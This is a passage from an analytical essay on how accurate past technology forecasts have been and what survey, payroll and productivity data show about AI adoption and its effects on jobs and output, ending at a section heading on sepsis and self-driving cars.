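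American unemployment averaged 5.2 per cent that year. By 1969 it had fallen to 3.5 per cent, and over 8 million more people were in work. In 1966 a national commission on automation reported that technology eliminates jobs but not work, and blamed the earlier unemployment mainly on weak demand. A tax cut and the Vietnam War contributed to the boom, so it isn't a clean test of how machines affect employment. Still, the committee was plainly wrong that the link between jobs and income was already breaking.

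In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 they were still far from being able to. Yet Simon didn't expect mass unemployment. He thought people would keep whatever work they were comparatively best at, and in 1966 he told readers of the *New York Review of Books* that the next generation's economic problems would come from scarcity, not from too much abundance.

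So Simon badly overestimated what machines would be able to do but was right about jobs. This only partly vindicates him. His argument about jobs was supposed to hold even if machines could do everything, and it went untested because machines that capable didn't arrive.

### How researchers score old forecasts

Scoring every forecast in a set is a fairer way to measure how often forecasters are wrong than citing famous failures, which people remember because they failed.

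In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each innovation on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scores technology forecasts on the accuracy of their dates. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) does the same for forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, including forecasts of population, energy and the economy. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), ten senior US Army scientists scored predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020.

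| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Judges' average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event came close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Event came close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% (average mark) |

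A forecast counted as "close" if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. The rule is looser over long periods, so a forty-year forecast has a window of twenty-four years. This may help explain why Mullins found no loss of accuracy at longer horizons, but not why Fye and colleagues put the accuracy of long-range forecasts at 14 per cent while Mullins, who worked on both studies, put it at 35. The choice of documents must matter a good deal.

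Kott and Perconti got a much higher figure partly because they used a looser standard. They counted a technology as achieved if a prototype had completed its tests, if a company offered it for sale, or if any country was using it, even experimentally. They also dropped the forecasters' caveats and gave partial credit. Their list includes nearly opposite forecasts, with one forecaster expecting an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020 and another expecting no such guns on the ground or in the air. When they judged forecasts only on whether they had pointed to a promising line of research, the score rose to 89 per cent.

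They ignored use because armies often don't field a weapon until they need it, so a lack of users may only mean that there was no war. But the resulting score therefore measures only how accurate forecasts of capability were. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

Vague forecasts are the hardest to check. Mullins's team kept a dictionary that fixed the meaning of loose terms, and excluded eight forecasts that used words such as "perhaps" or made causal claims. Even then, they could verify only 435 of the remaining 761. Some predictions in a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, seemed to describe things that already existed. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, though the bazooka dates from 1942. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation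 of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that Albright's judges agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", a phrase that could mean many different things.

### Which forecasts did best

Past forecasts were most clearly successful in computing. About 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. Albright suggests that forecasters could follow steady improvements in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. In Kott and Perconti's list of military forecasts, the average accuracy score was 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones, such as guns and vehicles.

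In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trends were also more accurate than expert opinion, at 48 per cent against 16 per cent. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from that one RAND study, so the low figure may only show that the study was bad. Fye and colleagues found, more usefully, that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

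*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions about technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Mullins's economic forecasts fit this pattern, with only 17 of 91 correct, but more than half of them came from scenario exercises, which also did poorly elsewhere.

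This is a problem for AI forecasting because the questions that matter most to governments and workers are about AI's effects, even though AI belongs to the field in which capability forecasts have the best record. Wise also found that predictions of a continuing status quo were about as unreliable as predictions of change, so the record does not favour people who expect little to change.

All these results call for caution. Open Philanthropy, the funder that commissioned Mullins's study, found it difficult to learn from the results. A list of predictions also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than any problem with how they scored the forecasts.

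### Is a hit rate of 40 per cent good?

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, thought the record of futurists was better than its reputation. For his article *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the research group Arb scored predictions looking at least thirty years ahead from non-fiction by three science-fiction writers.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Purely technical predictions correct | All correct, if near misses and ambiguous cases count as wrong |
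|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 44% | 73% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 28% |

Some past forecasts were impressively accurate. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

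The same marks also support the opposite reading. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses and ambiguous cases, but near misses are still wrong, and the last column counts these cases most harshly. Several hits were easy. Heinlein, for example, got credit for saying that there would be no time travel, but he was right on one of the seventeen predictions that Arb rated difficult. A forecaster can also be right for the wrong reason, which is no ground for trusting the next forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for extending exponential trends, did much worse with twenty-year forecasts than with ten-year ones. His false or weakly false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true or weakly true ones by almost three to one, yet Karnofsky places his record between "mediocre" and "fine".

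Much of this disagreement is about what the forecasts are for. Karnofsky wants to know whether long-range forecasts deserve any attention, and a hit rate of 40 per cent on bold claims is enough for that, but not for a government planning to build reactors on the basis of a single forecast. Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence was a worse fault than their inaccuracy. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list. If Muehlhauser is right to read this as the share they expected to come true, they were about half as accurate as they thought.

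### AI forecasts that have come due

The most quoted forecast about AI and jobs comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They defined high risk as a probability above 70 per cent. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged 70 occupations by hand. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, using ratings of how much each required abilities such as dexterity, originality and persuasion.

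American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and more than 155 million a decade later. This growth doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, because they estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many would disappear, and the second decade of their forecast isn't over. Their ranking of occupations is easier to test. They rated writers and application software developers among the safest, each with about a 4 per cent probability of automation, yet within ten years language models were producing both prose and code. Their overall estimate also depended on the method. A 2016 study for the OECD looked at the tasks within each job and estimated that 9 per cent of jobs could be automated.

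In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in radiology, a record, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

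Some evidence supports him on images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. They had breast screening either with AI supporting the radiologists or with the usual two radiologists reading each scan. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's report on the trial.

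The trial tested radiologists working with AI rather than AI alone, and only on one task. If screening mammograms take up a tenth of a department's reading time, cutting that work by 44 per cent saves 4.4 per cent of the total, and a 5 per cent rise in the number of scans would more than offset the saving. Radiologists also perform biopsies, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton was partly right about what AI would be able to do with an image, but his advice about training was bad, and a hospital that followed it would now be short of radiologists.

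Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) forecast, year by year, steadily better chatbots and AI assistants. It also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into ideological territories. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about social effects were not even right in direction overall. This verdict fits their own argument that social effects are harder to predict, but Kokotajlo conceded the point in a discussion with one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many people wrongly expected AI manipulation of elections to be imminent, while AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers.

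Shorter forecasts don't divide so neatly. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions, nearly all for a year ahead, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. An analysis of its forecasts up to 2024, which gave half marks for partial hits, scored predictions about products, adoption and company behaviour at 75 per cent, research at 63 per cent, and investment and geopolitics at 38 per cent each. The groups are small, with only ten predictions in the highest-scoring one, and the forecasters marked their own work. Many of the misses came true later, including a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year.

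### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics tend to collect forecasts that overestimated technological change, but recent forecasts of AI capability have often been too low, including some by very good forecasters.

A 2022 forecasting tournament had 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what had happened by 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

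| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated the growth of physical plant. Across all resolved questions, even the median forecast was no more accurate than simply extending the current trend.

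AI's progress in mathematics then went beyond the Olympiad. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

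The proof arrived surprisingly early, about a year after the panel's paper, though its arrival doesn't make the 60 per cent forecast wrong. If the chance had been the same every year, 60 per cent over fifteen years would come to about 6 per cent a year. One event with a 6 per cent chance is unremarkable, but it followed an Olympiad result that superforecasters had put at 2.3 per cent. Together, the two look more like a tendency to underestimate AI in mathematics.

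Forecasters have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best result was 40.7. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, were fairly close. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 percentage points too low.

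*Futurism's Track Record*, which draws on a reading of many older predictions, holds that respectable opinion almost always underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but expect it too soon and have little idea of the social consequences. These are impressions rather than counts, though they fit Kokotajlo's case quite well. They don't give a rule for correcting forecasts. Simon's forecast about machines was too bold, and Fye and colleagues found that events came later than predicted about as often as they came earlier.

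### Turning a track record into a probability

A forecaster can use past cases without assuming that the next one will turn out the same. The first step is to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to set a forecast's starting probability. Suppose a historian lists 20 technologies that people once heralded as transformative and decides that 2 of them transformed the economy. The starting probability that a newly heralded technology will do so is then 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. These numbers are invented because there is no agreed list.

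New evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

*New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the technology is transformative ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)*

If the evidence is nine times more likely to appear for a transformative technology than for any other, it raises odds of 1 to 9 to even odds, or a probability of 50 per cent. For example, if the evidence appears for 90 per cent of transformative technologies and 10 per cent of the others, we would expect to find it in 1.8 of the 2 successes and 1.8 of the 18 failures. A technology with this evidence is therefore equally likely to belong to either group.

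Evidence that is nine times likelier for a success than for a failure is hard to find. An impressive demonstration probably doesn't meet that standard, because Concorde flew and the first nuclear power stations worked. If nearly all 20 technologies had equally good demonstrations, the probability stays close to 10 per cent. Large measured gains at ordinary firms would be much stronger evidence, since most of the failures never produced any. The ratio for AI's results in mathematics is hard to estimate because none of the earlier technologies did anything comparable.

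Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. A second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent if it were independent. But a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so ten good scores are much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

The estimate also depends on which past technologies the forecaster lists. If 1 in 20 succeeded, the same evidence, which multiplies the odds by nine, gives a probability of 32 per cent. If 4 in 20 succeeded, it gives 69 per cent. A forecaster who lists only steam, electricity and computers has included no failures, and will reach a high probability on almost any evidence.

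## How widely and how deeply AI is used so far

About a quarter of American businesses and about half of American employees use AI, but it assists with only about 6 per cent of working hours. The figures differ so much because the surveys count different things. The business figure comes from the US Census Bureau, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports it from a Goldman Sachs research note. The employee figure comes from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The figure for hours comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed Americans since 2024 about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request). The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their results for the second quarter of 2026.

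| What the survey counts | Latest US figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI in any business function | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| Employees using AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | Gallup |
| Employees using AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup |
| Employees using AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup |
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work last week | 39.2% | The FRED Blog |
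| Working hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% | The FRED Blog |

Gallup's 53 per cent includes anyone who asks a chatbot for help three times a year, so the last rows measure intensity much better. Dividing 6.3 by 39.2 gives 16 per cent, so if users work average hours, a weekly user has AI's help for about six and a half hours of a forty-hour week. Each of those hours saves about 21 minutes, if people judge their own time savings correctly.

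AI use at work has so far grown mainly by reaching more people. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2 per cent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it assisted with 4.1 per cent of work hours. Since then the number of users has grown by 39 per cent, but assisted hours per user have grown by only about 11 per cent. New users probably use AI less than experienced ones, so this average probably hides some increase among people who started early.

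### Why businesses report less AI than workers do

In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and 3.7 per cent said yes. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 per cent. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and measured adoption jumped to about 18 per cent, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment*. About 8 points of the 21-point rise in measured adoption, from 3.7 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2026, therefore come from the change in wording.

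The growth since that change is real, and slightly faster than businesses expected. Six months before the latest reading, their plans implied that 22.7 per cent would be using AI by now. In late 2023, by contrast, they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent, according to TechInformed.

Most of the remaining gap between businesses and workers exists because larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Staff also use AI without any decision by the firm. The paper reports that workers used AI in their tasks at 23 per cent of firms, or 41 per cent weighted by employment.

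Firms that have adopted AI mostly use it narrowly. Of those using it in a business function, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Few employers appear to have reorganised around it. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 65 per cent of employees at organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

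### Differences between countries, industries and jobs

In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 per cent across six European countries, according to *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The European figures ranged from 36 per cent in Britain to 26 per cent in Italy. Among firms, 7 per cent in America and 4 per cent in the European Union used AI to produce goods or services in 2025, though about 20 per cent of European firms used it for some purpose.

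Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics account for 55 per cent of the gap in AI use between American and European workers. Bick and colleagues can account for nearly all of the gap when they also allow for how much employers encourage AI use. This doesn't prove that encouragement increases use, because employers may encourage AI most where their staff already find it useful.

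AI use varies more between industries than between countries. Gallup finds that 44 per cent of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 29 per cent in finance, 24 per cent in professional services, and between 8 and 17 per cent in the other seven industries it tracks. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use AI.

Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises a more detailed survey of nearly 14,000 workers, who reported which of their main tasks they regularly did with AI. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks were done with AI by a majority of the workers who performed them. Use was highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61.3 per cent of the workers who did that task. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from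 patients.

Economists often predict adoption from "exposure" scores, which rate how much of a job AI could affect. These scores explain roughly half of the variation in adoption between occupations and tasks, but they are far off for some occupations. One score implied that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, but 16.8 per cent do, probably because privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes discourage it. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49 per cent reported using AI, about double the prediction, though a figure for so small an occupation must come from few respondents.

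Exposure scores are much worse at predicting which individuals will use AI. People doing nearly the same work differ widely in their use of it, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience seems to matter more, since workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. That could mean that people learn to find uses for it, or that the people who kept using it were those who found it useful from the start.

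### PCs and the internet at the same age

The number of people using generative AI can be compared unusually well with the number who used personal computers, because a survey on AI reused an old question about computers. In 1984, three years after the launch of the IBM PC, the US government asked workers whether they used a computer for their job, and 25 per cent said yes. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked the same question about generative AI two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and 26 per cent said yes (*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 2024). By May 2026, three and a half years after the launch, the figure was 45 per cent.

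Part of that increase comes from revisions, since the researchers' current series puts August 2024 at 33 per cent rather than the original 26. The share rose 12 points between then and May 2026. Adding that rise to the original figure still gives 38 per cent, well ahead of the PC at a similar age.

AI's lead over the PC is larger outside work. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts overall adoption at 39.4 per cent in August 2024, against 20 per cent for PCs three years after their mass launch. Households had to buy equipment to use a PC or the internet, but not to use ChatGPT. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* attributes much of AI's faster overall adoption to use at home.

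Choosing 1981 as the starting date makes the PC's spread look faster than it was. Businesses had already used computers for decades, and a clerk at a mainframe terminal would also have answered yes in the 1984 survey. Computers took far longer than three years to reach 25 per cent of workers if the count starts with the first office computers. One could also date generative AI from the language models before ChatGPT, but useful ones were only a few years older.

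Intensity of use is harder to compare because the 1984 question allowed only a yes or no answer. In late 2024, 32 per cent of people who used AI at work used it for an hour or more on the days they used it, 47 per cent for 15 to 59 minutes, and 21 per cent for less. A typist with a word processor in 1984 may well have used it for most of the day. AI could therefore have more users than the PC had at the same age and still take up a smaller share of the working day.

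### The dispute over record speed

The research group Epoch AI argues that people have adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology. In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, the group measured how long household technologies such as electricity and the microwave took to reach given shares of American homes, and extended the trend to 2022. On that trend, a product launched in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10 per cent of homes and 10.5 years to reach 30 per cent. The group estimates that 10 per cent of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30 per cent about six months later.

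In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion, because a capability's effects depend on how many people use it, for how long and for what. They are particularly scornful of a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, much sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Instagram was of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was at first open only by invitation, and Netflix required a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to have changed how they work.

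Their objection to the chart is right, but later figures weaken one of their supporting arguments. They note that ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users over the following year, and argue that growth slowed once curious people had tried it. Figures collected by Epoch AI show total users rising from 110 million in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025. These counts may not all define a user in the same way, but growth on that scale is hard to attribute to curiosity.

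Another of their examples can support either side. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, so use lagged far behind deployment. But users at first had to choose these models from a menu, and use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically. This change to the product removed much of the delay and required users to learn very little.

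The evidence on hours favours Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compared the 40 per cent of American adults who used generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours it then assisted. The current figure of 6.3 per cent is above that range, but almost 94 per cent of working hours still don't involve AI. As its researchers acknowledge, Epoch AI's comparison is also weakened by fitting the trend only to technologies that eventually reached 70 per cent of homes.

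Both sides can be right, because generative AI has probably reached more people in its first few years than any earlier workplace technology, but most of them use it lightly. Its rapid uptake is weak evidence of how quickly people will come to depend on it.

### What people pay for

Payment is a useful check on surveys, because people rarely go on paying for something they don't use. Epoch AI's figures for ChatGPT show 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024, and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025. The paying share fell from about 5.5 to 4 per cent while the number of paying users more than tripled. Use per person may still have risen a good deal. OpenAI said the volume of text its systems handled grew fiftyfold in the year to October 2024, while the number of ChatGPT users grew about threefold. Some of the increase in text came from longer answers, which take no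 effort from the user.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is a very large sum for a four-year-old product, but it equals only about 0.15 per cent of American GDP, and many of the customers are abroad. Revenue is also hard to measure. A widely reported figure of $70 billion in September included the full value of sales through partners, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

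Data on business spending can also mislead. Epoch AI estimated from card payments by customers of Ramp, a finance company, that nearly 40 per cent of American businesses were paying for AI by mid-2025. The Census Bureau's figure was then about 9 per cent. The bureau was still asking its narrower question, but Epoch AI warns that Ramp's customers are also likely to be early adopters.

### From time saved to output

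Software development is the best place to look for AI's effects on output, because programmers were among the first heavy users and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can speed up coding without an obvious fall in quality, but weaker evidence about the value of the code, since developers who know that management is counting pull requests may submit smaller ones.

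The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). On those figures, each release took up to about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have gone into better software, which a count of releases would not show, but much better software would probably have been downloaded more.

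The gains are harder to find in companies' accounts. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. According to Trendflows' *The 50% Milestone No One Is Celebrating*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries found that 89 per cent had seen no change in productivity from AI over three years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, describes Goldman's analysis of company reports for the last quarter of 2025, which found gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses. But only 10 per cent of S&P 500 management teams had quantified AI's effect on any particular use, and only 1 per cent had quantified its effect on earnings. Companies with disappointing results had little reason to publish them, so the 30 per cent is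 probably too high for a typical firm.

Workers and executives could both be reporting accurately. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may use the hour to polish it, answer email or go home, and none of these will change the firm's sales.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark from 11 occupations likely to use chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time on average. Comparing workers before and after chatbots arrived, the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. The records make this stronger evidence than an opinion survey, but they end in 2024, before AI agents that carry out long tasks were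 in common use.

### Jobs

In a Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7 per cent of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the previous six months, while 2.3 per cent said it had increased the number and 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it. Tabarrok notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. The percentages count every firm equally, so a large company that cut thousands of jobs would count the same as a café that hired one person.

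Counts of layoffs have the opposite problem, because they depend on what large companies announce. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Employers can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and they can shrink a team quietly by not replacing people who leave. Using a model meant to include such effects, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026. Announced cuts also vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

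The sharpest argument is about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, even after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not show a similar fall.

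Critics reply that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole, and found that some of the shifts blamed on AI had begun before ChatGPT. This doesn't contradict a fall in employment among a group of young workers too small to move the total much. Allowing for firm-level shocks answers part of the objection about technology companies, but a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners first, with or without AI.

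Unemployment among young technology workers is now above the rate for technology workers overall. But workers aged 35 and over suffer most after losing a job to AI, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These findings could both be true if firms are hiring fewer beginners, while experienced people who lose their jobs find it harder to get another.

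### The national productivity figures

American output per hour rose by 85 per cent between 1995 and 2025, or about 2.1 per cent a year. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the idea of the productivity J-curve, estimated growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, roughly double the average of the previous decade. He thought the economy was starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI. A few weeks later Goldman reported finding no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy. In July 2026 the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* observed that companies increasingly credited AI for their productivity gains, although its effects weren't clear in aggregate data.

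Workers' own estimates give a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed to productivity growth. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the share of working hours saved by AI rose from 1.62 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16 per cent a year later. In their 2024 paper, they calculated that saving 1.4 per cent of hours could raise productivity by 1.1 per cent. At the same rate, the increase over that year would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth, if people spent all the saved time on equally productive work. That would explain less than a third of the acceleration that Brynjolfsson described, and it is small enough to be hidden by normal fluctuations in the statistics.

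Even so, 0.4 points a year is about six times the rate in Acemoglu's ten-year forecast. Both figures can be right about the present only if much of the time that workers save never becomes output. The Danish results and the software releases suggest that much of it doesn't.

Comparisons between industries seem to show a much larger effect. *Mind the Gap* reports that American industries where 10 percentage points more of the workers used AI had 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. European industries showed a similar pattern, and a check on the years 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, found no significant link. Bick and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be causal, and the implied effect looks too large. If every 10 points of adoption added 2.9 points of growth, adoption by 43 per cent of workers would have raised American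 productivity by about 12 per cent in three years. Productivity usually grows by only about 6 per cent in that time from all causes.

The industries that use AI most also differ from the rest in other ways. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few of them while their payrolls shrink. A software company that hired too many people in 2021 and later laid off a tenth of them without losing sales would show an 11 per cent rise in output per worker even if nobody used AI.

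## The argument that AI will spread like earlier technologies

Generative AI has many users but assists with few working hours. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think powerful technologies normally spread this way. They set out their case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. "Normal" doesn't mean minor, since they call electricity and the internet normal too. Their essay also covers safety, but its economic argument stands separately and has four premises:

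1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. A new capability passes through four stages on the way: methods, products, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and institutions.
3. Each stage has its own speed limit.
4. Better models don't remove the limits that lie outside the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects will be gradual even if AI research speeds up without bound. Their premises alone don't show how long the limits outside research will last. Their estimate of decades comes from the history of electricity, computers and the internet, so the forecast depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies.

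### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give an example of each stage. The limits come from the essay and from *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which he and Kapoor published five months later.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Expensive computing, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
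| Products | An AI code editor | Testing in real conditions, where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn a tool and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and social norms |

Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 15 years, 25 in total. If AI research became instantaneous, the total would fall only to 23 years. If better models also halved each later stage, it would fall to 11.5. Real stages overlap, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop between products and use, but the example shows that faster AI progress alone would weaken their argument much less than better AI that shortens the later stages.

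### Sepsis, self-driving cars and the law

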